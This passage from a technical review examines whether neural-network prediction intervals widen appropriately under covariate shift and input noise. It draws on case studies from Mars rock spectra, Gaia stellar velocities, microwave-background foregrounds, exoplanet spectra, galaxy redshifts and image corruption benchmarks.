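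Most of the error existed before the shift. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.1, the value a single network had learned in training. On new images from familiar countries, that network's root-mean-square error was 0.42, so the learned value was about four times too small, probably because of variance overfitting. Much of the apparent difference between Bayesian methods may therefore reflect how well the disagreement among each method's predictions compensated for this underestimate. By contrast, the adjusted 90% intervals of Gustafsson and colleagues covered 82% to 87% of images from new countries.

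### Rock spectra from Mars

A laser on NASA's Curiosity rover turns a spot of rock into glowing plasma, and the spectrum of the light reveals the rock's composition. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025) trained networks to predict the percentages of nine oxides from intensities at 5,605 wavelengths, using data from 375 rock and soil standards measured on Earth. They compared an ensemble, mean-field variational inference and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

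On 48 other samples from Earth, the nominal 95% intervals covered an average of 99% of values for the ensemble, 96% for Laplace and 95% for variational inference. On potassium oxide, however, coverage was 98% for the ensemble but only 87% for Laplace and 80% for variational inference. The ensemble's intervals were also the widest, averaging 5.0 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Laplace and 4.7 for variational inference. Hinds and colleagues trained 30 networks for the ensemble but kept only 11, because the others had learned to predict a constant.

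They then applied the models to 253 spectra from Mars. The epistemic share of the variance generally rose more for the ensemble than for variational inference, though the change varied between oxides. For Laplace it stayed negligible. The noise variance did not depend on the input, so a larger epistemic share means a wider interval. But the true composition of the Martian rocks is generally unknown, so nobody can check whether the ensemble's intervals widened enough or whether the widest intervals belong to the worst predictions.

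## Sky regions, distant stars and faint galaxies

Astronomers can often check a network's prediction later, when a better instrument measures the same object. Objects that still lack such a measurement tend to be fainter or farther away than those that have one, or to lie in parts of the sky that earlier surveys covered poorly, so applying a network to them usually involves covariate shift.

### What a missing region of sky changes

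If a network's inputs include stars' positions, removing every star in one patch of sky from the training data leaves a gap in the inputs. In three dimensions, the gap is a cone that starts at the Sun and widens with distance. A patch 3.7° across is 0.06 kiloparsecs (kpc) wide at 1 kpc (about 3,260 light years) and still less than half a kiloparsec wide at 7 kpc, so stars on either side would constrain a smooth function well. A patch 30° across would be a much harder test, because it would already be 1.3 kpc wide at 2.4 kpc.

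Even if positions are not inputs, the sky region can still affect the data. Dust makes stars look redder and fainter, and crowded fields blend the light of neighbouring stars. Surveys also observe some areas for longer than others, and the mix of old and young stars varies. *Stellar Atmospheric Parameters From Gaia BP/RP Spectra using Uncertain Neural Networks* (Fallows and Sanders, 2024) estimates temperatures and chemical abundances without correcting the spectra for dust, so its network has to learn the effect of dust from the training stars. For that network, a region with more dust of the same kind would be a covariate shift, but a region where dust changed colours differently would be a conditional shift, because the same spectrum could then come from a different kind of star.

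A random split of stars does not test whether intervals widen in unfamiliar regions of sky. One velocity model discussed below had 16.2 million training stars, or about 80 for every area of sky the size of the full Moon, so a randomly chosen test star has training stars all around it, many of them behind the same dust. A direct test would withhold a whole patch of sky, retrain the network, and compare interval width with error inside the patch. Withholding a band of Galactic latitude and reporting only accuracy would show whether the predictions transfer, but not whether the intervals widen.

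### Eleven million velocities predicted in advance

Gaia, a European space telescope, measured the positions and proper motions (movements across the sky) of about 1.5 billion stars. Measuring radial velocity, the speed towards or away from us, requires a suitable spectrum, which far fewer stars have. In *The missing radial velocities of Gaia*, Naik and Widmark (2023) checked predictions they had published shortly before Gaia's June 2022 data release, which raised the number of measured radial velocities from 7.2 million to 33.8 million.

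The Bayesian neural network has five inputs, three for a star's position in the Galaxy and two for its proper motion. It uses the weight distributions of mean-field variational inference but a different training objective. At each step, the method draws 250 sets of weights and turns the resulting velocities into a smooth probability distribution. It then adjusts the weight distributions to make the measured velocity more probable.

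The network has no variance head, so the spread of the weights must represent both uncertainty about the function and the real scatter in stellar velocities. Because the prior is flat, the objective has no term that pulls the weights towards a prior. It also has no term that directly rewards wide intervals where training stars are absent, so any widening there is extrapolation, as it is with a variance head.

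The predictions covered 16.5 million stars. Gaia's new release had velocities for 14.6 million of them, and Naik and Widmark kept the 10,953,995 with measurement errors below 5 km/s. For each star, they calculated $F$, the predicted probability of a velocity below the measured one. If the predicted distributions are right, $F$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $h(F)$ be the height of its histogram, scaled so that an even spread gives a height of 1 everywhere. They define the error rate as

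$$E=\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 |h(F)-1|\,dF.$$

The error rate was about 1.5%. If all errors were normal, the rate would be the same with every predicted standard deviation 3% too large, and 32% with every one half the right size.

Slightly too few values of $F$ fell near 0 and 1, which means the intervals were a little too wide. A small bulge near 0.2, which did not depend on the stars' brightness, position, motion or distance, suggests the network overestimated some velocities. An earlier network from another group was about as accurate, but its uncertainties were around 20% larger. On the 2.25 million stars in both catalogues, its error rate was 5.5%, compared with 1.7% for the Bayesian network.

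The overall error rate can be low even if the widths are wrong in some places. If half the intervals were 20% too wide and the other half 17% too narrow, the error rate would also be about 1.5%. That mixture would produce too many extreme values of $F$ rather than too few, but a milder one could go unnoticed.

The result also depends on how much the checked stars differed from the training stars. The checked stars had no velocities in the earlier release, which favoured bright stars, so they were probably fainter and farther away on average than the training stars. However, the limit on measurement error removed a quarter of the newly measured stars, and those were probably fainter still. Naik and Widmark do not compare the distances of the checked and training stars. The network performed about as well on the checked stars as it had on held-out stars from the earlier release, which suggests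 that the shift was mild. The blind test is therefore strong evidence of good calibration on new stars, but it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

### Stars beyond the training range

A second model in the same study, an ensemble of 16 Bayesian networks trained on the new release, provides better evidence on extrapolation. Using 16 networks instead of one made no appreciable difference to precision or accuracy. Naik and Widmark trained only on stars with precise measurements, including distance errors below 5%, but tested on 6.7 million stars without these restrictions. Half the training stars were within 0.9 kpc of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy, and 99% were within 3.9 kpc. Many test stars were much farther away.

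The median predicted uncertainty was 29 km/s, compared with a standard deviation of 43.6 km/s for all measured velocities in the test set. Uncertainty rose slowly with distance up to about 3 kpc and then quickly, to around 100 km/s. Uncertainty also rose quickly once the distance error exceeded about 10%, partly because the method resamples the inputs within their errors. Each trend remained with the other variable held fixed.

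Naik and Widmark interpret the rise beyond 3 kpc as a sign that the model detects unfamiliar inputs, but it may also have a simpler cause. They subtract the Sun's approximate position from the inputs, so distance from the Sun is roughly distance from zero, and a mean-field network's uncertainty tends to grow with that distance anyway. A gap in the data near the Sun would be a more demanding test for such a network.

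To compare width with error, they divided the plane of the Galaxy into squares 0.4 kpc across. Error rates were a few percent within about 7 kpc of the Sun and grew beyond that. Small samples caused some of this growth, because even perfect predictions have a positive error rate when there are few stars. With $n$ stars and ten histogram bins, the expected rate is about $1.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 17% for 50 stars, the minimum they allowed per square. But some squares with many stars also had high error rates.

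They also divided the sky into 3,072 equal patches. The median error rate was 4.0%, well above the overall 1.4%, but chance alone would produce 4% in a patch with 900 stars. The clear exceptions were the Large and Small Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. Poor distance estimates can place their stars much closer to the Sun than they are, so the network treats them as ordinary Milky Way stars. Including only stars with precise distances eliminated the high error rates there. The map shows where the intervals fail, but it does not test them on withheld regions, because the training set was not restricted to one part of the sky.

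Naik and Widmark consider the predictions reliable for stars within about 7 kpc with distance errors below about 20%. Beyond 7 kpc, the intervals are wide, but the predicted rotation of the Galaxy no longer matches the observed one. Their public catalogue covers 185 million stars without Gaia velocities, and 110 million of them meet both limits.

Two ground-based surveys had measured some of the catalogue's stars. The error rate was 2.1% for about 136,000 stars from the DESI survey, where the intervals were slightly too narrow, and 5.1% for 192,000 stars from the LAMOST survey, where they were too wide. The LAMOST figure leaves out the most extreme values of $F$, many of which probably came from faulty measurements or mismatched stars.

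### Microwave skies outside the training family

A November 2026 study of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, comes closer to withholding a region of sky. The polarisation of this radiation may contain traces of gravitational waves, whose strength cosmologists express as a ratio $r$. Dust and fast electrons in our Galaxy also emit polarised microwaves, and these *foregrounds* are brighter than the signal.

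In *Map-Level Inference of Primordial Gravitational Waves from the CMB*, Lonappan, Bayer and colleagues (2026) trained a heteroscedastic network to predict $r$ and its variance from simulated maps at six frequencies. With the ordinary Gaussian loss, training stalled and the network predicted almost the same value for every map, so they switched to β-NLL, then froze the mean and refitted only the variance. On new maps from the same family as the training maps, the nominal 68% intervals covered 70% of true values.

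All 20,000 training maps used one family of foregrounds, with a fixed large-scale pattern and random small-scale detail. Lonappan and colleagues tested the network on three other foreground models. They also rotated or reflected the Galaxy behind the observed area, so that each part of the area had different emission, and rescaled the brightness to match the original. The table gives errors, biases and predicted standard deviations in thousandths of $r$, for 150 maps per sky. The growth ratios are calculated from the reported errors and standard deviations.

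| Foreground sky | Root-mean-square error | Bias | Mean predicted standard deviation | Coverage of 68% intervals | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training family | 1.84 | −0.06 | 2.21 | 77% | 1.00 |
| Same pattern, fixed small-scale detail | 1.93 | −0.04 | 2.21 | 73% | 0.95 |
| Older model without random detail | 1.98 | −0.57 | 2.18 | 75% | 0.92 |
| Dust in several layers | 12.21 | 11.98 | 2.41 | 0% | 0.16 |
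| Rotated 90° | 3.91 | 3.32 | 2.44 | 33% | 0.52 |
| Rotated 180° | 2.17 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 71% | 0.86 |
| Rotated 270° | 2.60 | 1.57 | 2.35 | 65% | 0.75 |
| Reflected north to south | 11.92 | 11.68 | 2.48 | 0% | 0.17 |

Across the eight skies, intervals tended to be wider where predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 between mean width and error. But the widening on unfamiliar skies was tiny. For the layered dust, the error grew more than sixfold, while the predicted standard deviation grew by only 9%.

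Nearly all the extra error was bias. Without it, the predictions for the layered dust would have a standard deviation of 2.4, almost exactly what the network predicted. The same is true of the reflected sky. The intervals were the right width for the random scatter but did not account for the bias, which was five times as large.

Bayesian weights might not have helped much. Another version of the network used mean-field variational layers, which added an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.5 on familiar maps, compared with 2.2 for the noise. The epistemic part would have had to grow about 24-fold to match a bias of 12. Lonappan and colleagues did not report how this version performed on the unfamiliar skies.

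The problem is not specific to neural networks. A conventional statistical method that relied on the same simulations had larger errors on six of the seven unfamiliar skies. On the layered dust its error was smaller, but its intervals still covered only 43% of true values. Lonappan and colleagues propose training on many foreground models and on rotated skies, which would make these cases familiar inputs.

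Survey depth could cause a similar problem. The noise variance in the simulated maps differs by up to a factor of 1,000 between areas. The network received no information about depth but still learned to rely on the areas observed longest. All the simulations used the same observing pattern, so the intervals could also fail if a telescope scanned the sky differently.

### Planets with unfamiliar atmospheres

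When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks slightly different amounts of light at different wavelengths, depending on the gases in its atmosphere. The European Ariel telescope, due for launch in 2029, will use this effect to study about 1,000 planets. In *A public dataset of Ariel simulated observations*, Mugnai, Yip and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recover the amount of light blocked at 283 wavelengths from simulated images. One network predicted the average over all wavelengths and another predicted the variation around it. The error bars came from MC dropout.

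The training planets orbited two stars, and their atmospheres contained water, methane and carbon dioxide. The test planets' atmospheres contained other gases, and some test planets also differed in star, detector, size or orbit. In the better of two versions, the error rose from 86 parts per million on familiar planets to 542 on the test planets. These figures appear to be root-mean-square errors, because the errors in the average and in the variation add in quadrature, but Mugnai and colleagues label them mean squared errors.

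The error bars stayed about the same size, though Mugnai and colleagues judged this from plots and did not tabulate the widths. If the widths were unchanged, the growth ratio would be 0.16, as low as for the layered dust. Dropout could plausibly fail this way because it does not compare new inputs with the training data.

Predictions for the typical planet were better than the sixfold rise suggests. Most of the error was in the predicted average, and about 35 planets that blocked unusually large amounts of light had some of the worst errors. Multiplying the error bars by 0.7 improved the likelihood score on familiar planets, while multiplying them by 1.4 improved it on the test planets. This suggests that the widths needed differ by about a factor of two, but a user would not know which multiplier to apply to a new planet.

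Adding 50 test observations to the training set halved the error to 271 parts per million, and the error bars again hardly changed. Mugnai and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as overconfident, but predictions become less overconfident when errors shrink and error bars stay the same. The likelihood score improved from 0.42 to 0.49. Dropout's error bars seem not to have responded to the shift or to the added data that reduced it.

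### Rare stars

Dropout gave a more encouraging result for thinly sampled stars. Fallows and Sanders's network predicts six properties of a star from its Gaia spectrum, brightness and colours. Its reference values come from APOGEE, a ground-based survey with more detailed spectra. The predicted uncertainty combines the spread of predictions under dropout, the inputs' measurement errors and a learned variance.

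This uncertainty was lowest for values common in the training data and rose towards the edges of the range, so the intervals widened for rare stars. Only 118 training stars, for example, had more than about three times the Sun's proportion of iron. The dropout spread was the largest component for four of the six properties, including temperature and iron abundance.

It is less clear whether the intervals widened enough. Fallows and Sanders divided the errors by the predicted uncertainties and found distributions close to the ideal normal curve. The uncertainties were slightly too large for iron, temperature and surface gravity, and slightly too small for carbon, nitrogen and the alpha elements. But they made this comparison for the whole sample, which consists mostly of common stars. If the rarest 1% of stars had errors three times as large as predicted, the share of all errors beyond two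 standard deviations would rise only from 4.6% to 5.0%.

The network also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of the training data, so it tends to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. Fallows and Sanders say these biased predictions usually have larger uncertainties, which would let users filter them out. This supports using interval widths to rank predictions, but it doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough to cover the bias.

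### Bright and faint galaxies

Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and it indicates the galaxy's distance. A spectrum gives a precise value but takes a long time to collect, especially for faint galaxies. Networks can instead estimate redshift from a galaxy's brightness in a few colour filters.

In *Improving Photometric Redshift Estimation for Cosmology with LSST using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Jones, Do and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on 229,120 galaxies with known spectra. For 67.2% of test galaxies, the true redshift was within one predicted standard deviation, close to the expected 68%. But the test galaxies were a random tenth of the same sample, most of which is bright, so the result is weak evidence of how the network performs on faint galaxies.

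In *Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models*, Soriano, Do and colleagues (2026) added a second sample. Its typical galaxy is nearly 60 times fainter, and its reference redshifts come from observations in about 35 filters instead of spectra. They trained separate networks on the bright and faint samples and tested each on both. The Bayesian networks predict a standard deviation for every galaxy. The ordinary networks predict only a redshift, so Soriano and colleagues gave them intervals of constant width within each narrow range of redshift.

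The table shows the Bayesian networks' typical error, scaled by one plus the redshift, and the share of galaxies whose redshifts are more than three standard deviations from the prediction. For the ordinary networks, half the width of the 68% interval serves as one standard deviation. All the widths include a conformal correction, so they are not the raw network outputs.

| Training sample | Test sample | Typical error, Bayesian | Beyond three standard deviations, Bayesian | Beyond three standard deviations, constant width |
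|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.029 | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Bright | Faint | 0.077 | 3.1% | 23.0% |
| Faint | Faint | 0.058 | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Faint | Bright | 0.036 | 12.7% | 9.3% |

When the Bayesian network trained on bright galaxies was applied to faint ones, its typical error grew 2.7-fold, but the share of extreme misses hardly changed. With constant widths, that share rose from 9% to 23%. The Bayesian intervals therefore probably widened about as much as the errors grew. One likely reason is that the bright sample contains some fainter galaxies, from which the network could have learned that redshifts are less certain for faint inputs.

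Even so, the network tended to overestimate the redshifts of faint galaxies, so its misses fell mostly on one side. The correction also rescaled each galaxy's interval by an amount that depended on its reference redshift, which a user would not have for a new galaxy.

The opposite shift, from faint galaxies to bright ones, produced worse intervals. The Bayesian network trained on faint galaxies had a smaller typical error on bright ones, but the share of extreme misses rose from 2.3% to 12.7%. Soriano and colleagues trace one group of poor predictions to quasars, very bright galactic centres that were missing from the faint sample. The network mistook many of them for nearby galaxies. A network that has learned to associate brightness with certainty may give a narrow interval to a bright, cleanly measured object even when the object is unlike its training data.

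Differences between the reference redshifts complicate both comparisons. When Soriano and colleagues took the networks trained on the bright sample and tested them on only the brightest members of the faint sample, the errors had about the same scatter as on the bright sample but around 25 times the bias. Some of this bias may come from differences in how the two samples' redshifts were determined, which would be a conditional shift. The faint sample's reference redshifts also contain errors, and Soriano and colleagues estimate that the true prediction errors there could be 1.5 to 2 times as large as reported. The 3.1% share of extreme misses among faint galaxies may therefore be too low.

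## Noise added to the inputs

Faint galaxies also have noisier brightness measurements than bright ones, and noise in the inputs makes predictions worse even when the object resembles those in the training data. The training inputs may have been just as noisy as the later ones, or the noise may appear only after training, for example because a sensor has degraded. The noise can also vary from case to case, with its size given to the network as an extra input. The interval may need to widen in all these cases, but the network doesn't always have the information to widen it correctly.

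### Why noise is not pure covariate shift

Suppose the rent network was trained on floor areas measured by laser, and the owners of new flats estimate the areas themselves. Their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 square metres. Rent still depends on the true area, but a flat recorded as 60 square metres may actually be 55 or 65. Rents among flats recorded as 60 therefore vary more than in training. The relation between the recorded input and the target has changed, so this is conditional shift. The recorded areas are also slightly more spread out, which adds a small covariate shift.

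As in the earlier example of furnished flats, the kind of shift depends on which inputs the network receives. If the network also received the size of the measurement error, and the distribution of true areas stayed the same, an increase in noise would be covariate shift.

Without that extra input, the network can't distinguish a measured 60 from an estimated 60, so it gives both the same interval. In images and sensor recordings, however, noise shows up as grain between neighbouring pixels or jitter between successive readings. A network could learn to respond to these signs, but not from clean training data alone.

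### How much wider the interval should be

Let $x^*$ be the true input and $x=x^*+u$ the recorded one, where the error $u$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The target is $y=f(x^*)+\varepsilon$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Since $x^*=x-u$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$y=f(x-u)+\varepsilon\approx f(x)-f'(x)\,u+\varepsilon.$$

If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, the variance of the target around $f(x)$ is

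$$\sigma_{\text{required}}^2(x)\approx\sigma^2+f'(x)^2\,\tau^2.$$

The required variance is the target noise plus the squared slope times the input noise. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) adapts this rule from a 2011 regression method by McHutchon and Rasmussen. Input noise matters most where the output changes quickly and hardly at all where it is nearly constant, as *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) points out.

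If the slope is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the input and 0.3 on the target, the predictive variance should be $0.09+9\times0.04=0.45$, which is a standard deviation of 0.67. A network trained on clean inputs may still predict a standard deviation of 0.3, in which case its nominal 95% interval covers about 62% of targets. The table gives the same calculation for other slopes.

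| Slope | Required standard deviation | Coverage if the network still reports 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 62% |
| 6 | 1.24 | 37% |

Multiplying every interval by the same constant can't correct all four rows. The intervals have to widen most where the function is steepest, and the inputs there may not be the ones least like the training data.

*DnNP* (2026) proves a related result for neural processes, networks that take a small dataset as input and return predictions for new points. A model with a fixed output variance loses log-likelihood whenever input noise affects the target. Under normal distributions, the average loss is $\frac{1}{2}[r-\log(1+r)]$, where $r=f'(x)^2\tau^2/\sigma^2$. When $r$ is small, the loss is roughly $r^2/4$, so it grows with the fourth power of both the slope and the input noise. In the table, the loss is 0.04 per point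 at a slope of 1 and 1.20 at a slope of 3.

The rule assumes that the errors average zero. If owners overstate floor area by 5 square metres on average, a network with a slope of €20 per square metre predicts rents that are €100 too high, and increasing the noise variance in the formula does not correct this. *Input Bias Correction in Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) uses a known input bias to correct the mean and the remaining random error to increase the variance.

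The derivation also treats $u$ as independent of the recorded value, which is only approximately true. Suppose true floor areas are roughly normal with a mean of 65 square metres and a standard deviation of 20. A flat recorded as 90 square metres is then more likely to be smaller than that than larger. Its expected true area is 88.5 square metres, so the best prediction is €30 lower than it would be if the recorded area were exact.

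Finally, the rule covers only the effect of noise on the target. Input noise can reduce uncertainty about the function itself under a Gaussian process, as *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes* (2019) shows. For example, a Gaussian process might have a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and a single noise-free data point whose value equals the prior mean. Two length scales from that point, the function's variance is 0.98. If the input has noise with a standard deviation of one length scale, the variance falls to 0.85, because the true input may be much closer to the data point.

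### Noise already present in training

When the training inputs are as noisy as the test inputs, the noise causes no covariate shift. The training residuals include the effect of the noise, so a variance head can learn the required interval width from them.

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) tested how well predicted widths reflect input noise when the correct width is known. In one task, networks predicted points on a straight line from noisy inputs, where the correct standard deviation is the slope times the input noise. In the other, they predicted the total brightness of simulated galaxy images with noise in every pixel. For comparison, both tasks were also run with noise on the targets instead. The study used three noise levels and two methods: an ensemble of ten networks with variance heads, and evidential regression, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution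 over means and variances.

The predicted noise rose with the true noise in every case, but it agreed with the known value in only 7 of 12 tests for the ensemble and 2 of 12 for evidential regression. Both methods were least accurate on images with high pixel noise. Nevin and colleagues counted a result as calibrated if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the predicted widths across the test set. This criterion is easier to meet when the widths vary erratically, so even these counts may be too high.

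The image results have another explanation besides poor calibration. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so independent noise makes the standard deviation of their sum 32 times that of one pixel. That is the right width for a network that adds up the pixels. But the clean galaxies differed only in size, brightness and angle, so a network could learn what they look like and filter out part of the noise, in which case a smaller width would be correct. Comparing the widths with the networks' errors would distinguish the two explanations.

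### Noise that appears only after training

Early tests of corrupted inputs mostly used classifiers. In the benchmark *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 types of corruption to photographs, each at five intensities. They call this covariate shift, which is reasonable as long as the object remains recognisable. The table shows the calibration error across all 80 versions of two datasets.

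| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption intensified, and good calibration on clean images usually didn't mean good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. However, variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits.

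*Empirical Study of MC-Dropout in Various Astronomical Observing Conditions* (Kennamer, Ihler and Kirkby, 2019) examined how changes in observing conditions affect dropout's uncertainty. Dropout improved accuracy and calibration but still underestimated the uncertainty.

A later astronomical study allows a direct comparison of width and error in regression. When a massive galaxy bends the light of another galaxy behind it, the distant galaxy can appear as a ring or arcs, whose angular scale is the Einstein radius. *Neural network prediction of strong lensing systems with domain adaptation* (Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) trained networks with variance heads to predict this radius from almost noiseless simulated images, then tested them on images with realistic survey noise. The table shows five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Errors are in thousandths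 of an arcsecond and appear to be mean absolute errors, so the growth ratios are based on these rather than on root-mean-square errors.

| Run | Error, clean images | Error, noisy images | Growth of error | Growth of predicted standard deviation | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 69.3 | 4.2 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 58.5 | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
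| 4 | 15.0 | 81.8 | 5.5 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 24.0 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 0.73 |

The intervals hardly changed, and in run 3 they became narrower. Run 3 had an average loss of 15,503 on noisy images, which means the predicted variance for some of them was close to zero. In run 4, a nominal 95% interval would cover only about 30% of noisy images if the errors were normal.

The networks' internal features clearly separated clean images from noisy ones, so the information needed to widen the intervals was available. But the variance head was trained only on residuals from clean images, so nothing in its training linked the unfamiliar features to larger errors.

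The width did respond to noise in a test on room photographs. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, took a trained network that predicts the distance to every point in a photograph. They left it unchanged and trained a second network to estimate its error from the photograph and the predicted distances. At test time, they added noise to the photographs at seven levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

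The average predicted uncertainty rose with the noise. It rose almost as much when the second network received the noisy photograph with the distances predicted from the clean one, so that network was responding to the noise in the photograph as well as to changes in the predictions. The intervals therefore widened, but Bramlage and Curio compare uncertainty with error only in a plot and don't report the ratio of their growth.

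A study of satellite gyroscopes suggests that intervals can also widen too much. In *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained a network to correct gyroscope readings, using one-second windows of data from the gyroscope and two star trackers. They then disturbed the readings at three intensities with a combination of noise, vibration, drift and frozen star-tracker values.

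On undisturbed data, intervals of ±1 predicted standard deviation covered 64% of true corrections, slightly below the expected 68%. As the disturbances grew, both the predicted noise and the disagreement among five networks increased, and the disagreement distinguished the intensities more clearly. The standardised residuals, calculated from the predicted noise alone, moved closer to zero, so the predicted standard deviation grew faster than the errors and the growth ratio was above 1. The paper gives no figures for this ratio.

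This excess width may partly come from how the study measured error. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues kept the true correction unchanged when they disturbed the readings. But if a disturbance adds a constant to the gyroscope reading, the correction needed in orbit changes by the same amount, so errors measured against the old correction could be too small. The paper also leaves unclear whether the disturbances were new to the ensembles, because it describes them as absent from training but also mentions retraining the ensembles with them.

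The part of the uncertainty that responds to noise differs between studies. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added 2%, 4% and 6% noise to temperature and load measurements used to predict the ageing of insulation. The aleatoric part rose while the epistemic part stayed stable. The paper cites this as a sign of proper calibration, but calibration would require the rise to match the growth in error. In *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024), input noise changed the distributions of aleatoric and ensemble uncertainty about ten times as much as those of epistemic and MC dropout uncertainty. A monitoring system that used only MC dropout uncertainty could have missed the noise.

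### Giving the network the noise level

A network that receives the noise level could in principle learn the required width, including its dependence on the slope. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested networks with two sets of inputs, one for the measured values and one for their standard deviations. Their main tests were in classification. In Two Moons, the network predicts which of two interlocking crescents a point belongs to, and in Fashion-MNIST, it predicts which item of clothing an image shows. These tests measure whether confidence falls as the stated noise rises, so they give only indirect evidence about intervals.

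On Two Moons, the networks were trained with a noise level of 0.2 and tested at levels from 0 to 2. As the noise increased, confidence fell substantially for a five-member ensemble and for Flipout, a form of variational inference. It barely changed for dropout and for DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. When training on Two Moons included several noise levels, most methods learned to ignore the noise input, and their confidence hardly varied with it.

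The way the study simulated noise may explain this. According to the paper's description, the value input contained the clean data, and the noise input contained random numbers drawn with the stated standard deviation. The noise input therefore gave no information about how reliable the value input was, and learning to ignore it was correct. The falling confidence of ensembles and Flipout after training at a single noise level may show only that their networks extrapolate differently when an uninformative input becomes larger.

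Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich also ran a small regression test based on $x\sin(x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 10. Dropout and DropConnect gave wide intervals that didn't change with the stated noise. The ensemble's standard deviation rose as the stated noise rose, while Flipout mainly changed its mean prediction.

For this function, a rising average width doesn't show that the intervals widen appropriately, because the effect of input noise varies with $x$. The slope is about −9.4 at $x=9.4$, so input noise of 0.2 should contribute a standard deviation of 1.9 there. At the peak near $x=8$, the slope is zero and the noise contributes only about 0.2. That contribution comes from the curvature, which the first-order rule leaves out. The test did not compare the interval widths with these values.

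A more informative test would add real noise of varying size to the value input and also give the network the noise size. The training residuals would then grow with the noise size wherever the function is steep, and a variance head could learn this relation.

### Resampling inputs within their errors

Users who know the size of the measurement errors can also account for them without an extra input. In *Reconstructing the Stripping History of the Sagittarius Stream with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied stars that the Milky Way has pulled away from a small neighbouring galaxy. Their network uses each star's position, distance and motion to predict how long ago it left. They trained it on a simulation without measurement errors, where intervals of two predicted standard deviations on either side of the prediction covered about 95% of true values.

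For each real star, they draw 100 sets of inputs from a normal distribution centred on the measured values, with the spread given by the measurement errors. The network predicts a mean $\mu(x_j)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x_j)$ for every draw. The total variance is then

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_j\sigma^2(x_j)+\frac{1}{99}\sum_j\bigl(\mu(x_j)-\bar\mu\bigr)^2.$$

The law of total variance applies again, but the predicted means now vary across resampled inputs instead of across networks. For the line with slope 3, the average predicted variance is 0.09 and the variance of the means is about 0.36, so the total matches the required 0.45. Resampling also works when the function is curved, and it needs no retraining when the input errors change. Naik and Widmark use a similar procedure for their Gaia velocities.

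However, centring the draws on the measured values ignores which true values are more common. Noisy measurements can also push draws outside the region that the simulation covered, where the network's predictions may be poor. Resampling also cannot correct errors in the simulation. When Zhang and colleagues applied their network to a different simulation, the network's predictions for stars that had left long ago were systematically biased.

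To test the effect of noisy inputs, they retrained the network on simulated stars with realistic measurement errors. The mean squared error rose from 0.013 to 0.023, so the typical error rose by 33%. Their main scientific result, the relation between a star's composition and the time it left, hardly changed, which supports it. They didn't report coverage for the retrained network, so the check is not evidence that the interval widths are right.

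Combining the two remedies can count the same noise twice. A network trained on noisy inputs already includes the effect of that noise in its predicted variance, and resampling the inputs adds it again. In the example with slope 3, the predicted standard deviation would be 0.90 instead of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues also resampled the inputs of the retrained network, so its intervals may have been too wide. About 14% fewer real stars then passed their selection, which included a limit on predicted uncertainty.

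### Adding noise to the training data

Training on noisy copies of the inputs is simplest when the future noise is known. A variance head then learns the right average width for that mixture of noise levels. If the noise level can't be inferred from an input, the head will still make intervals too wide for clean inputs and too narrow for noisy ones.

Modellers can also add noise deliberately to widen intervals. *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes a model that uses a low-fidelity simulation of a flow to predict the high-fidelity one. In a test with two merging vortices, its predictions were accurate but its intervals were too narrow. Adding 5% to 20% Gaussian noise to the low-fidelity simulation widened the intervals and improved coverage, though accuracy began to fall at 20%. The width then depends on a noise level that the modeller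 must choose.

Training on degraded inputs can change a network's predicted variance without changing its mean prediction. Bramlage and Curio included blurred and recoloured photographs when they trained their second network. Its uncertainty estimates then separated mirrored rooms and street scenes from ordinary rooms much better, although neither shift resembled the blurring or recolouring. The test measured how well the estimates separated these images, so it doesn't establish that the larger uncertainties matched the errors.

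### Matching the features of clean and noisy images

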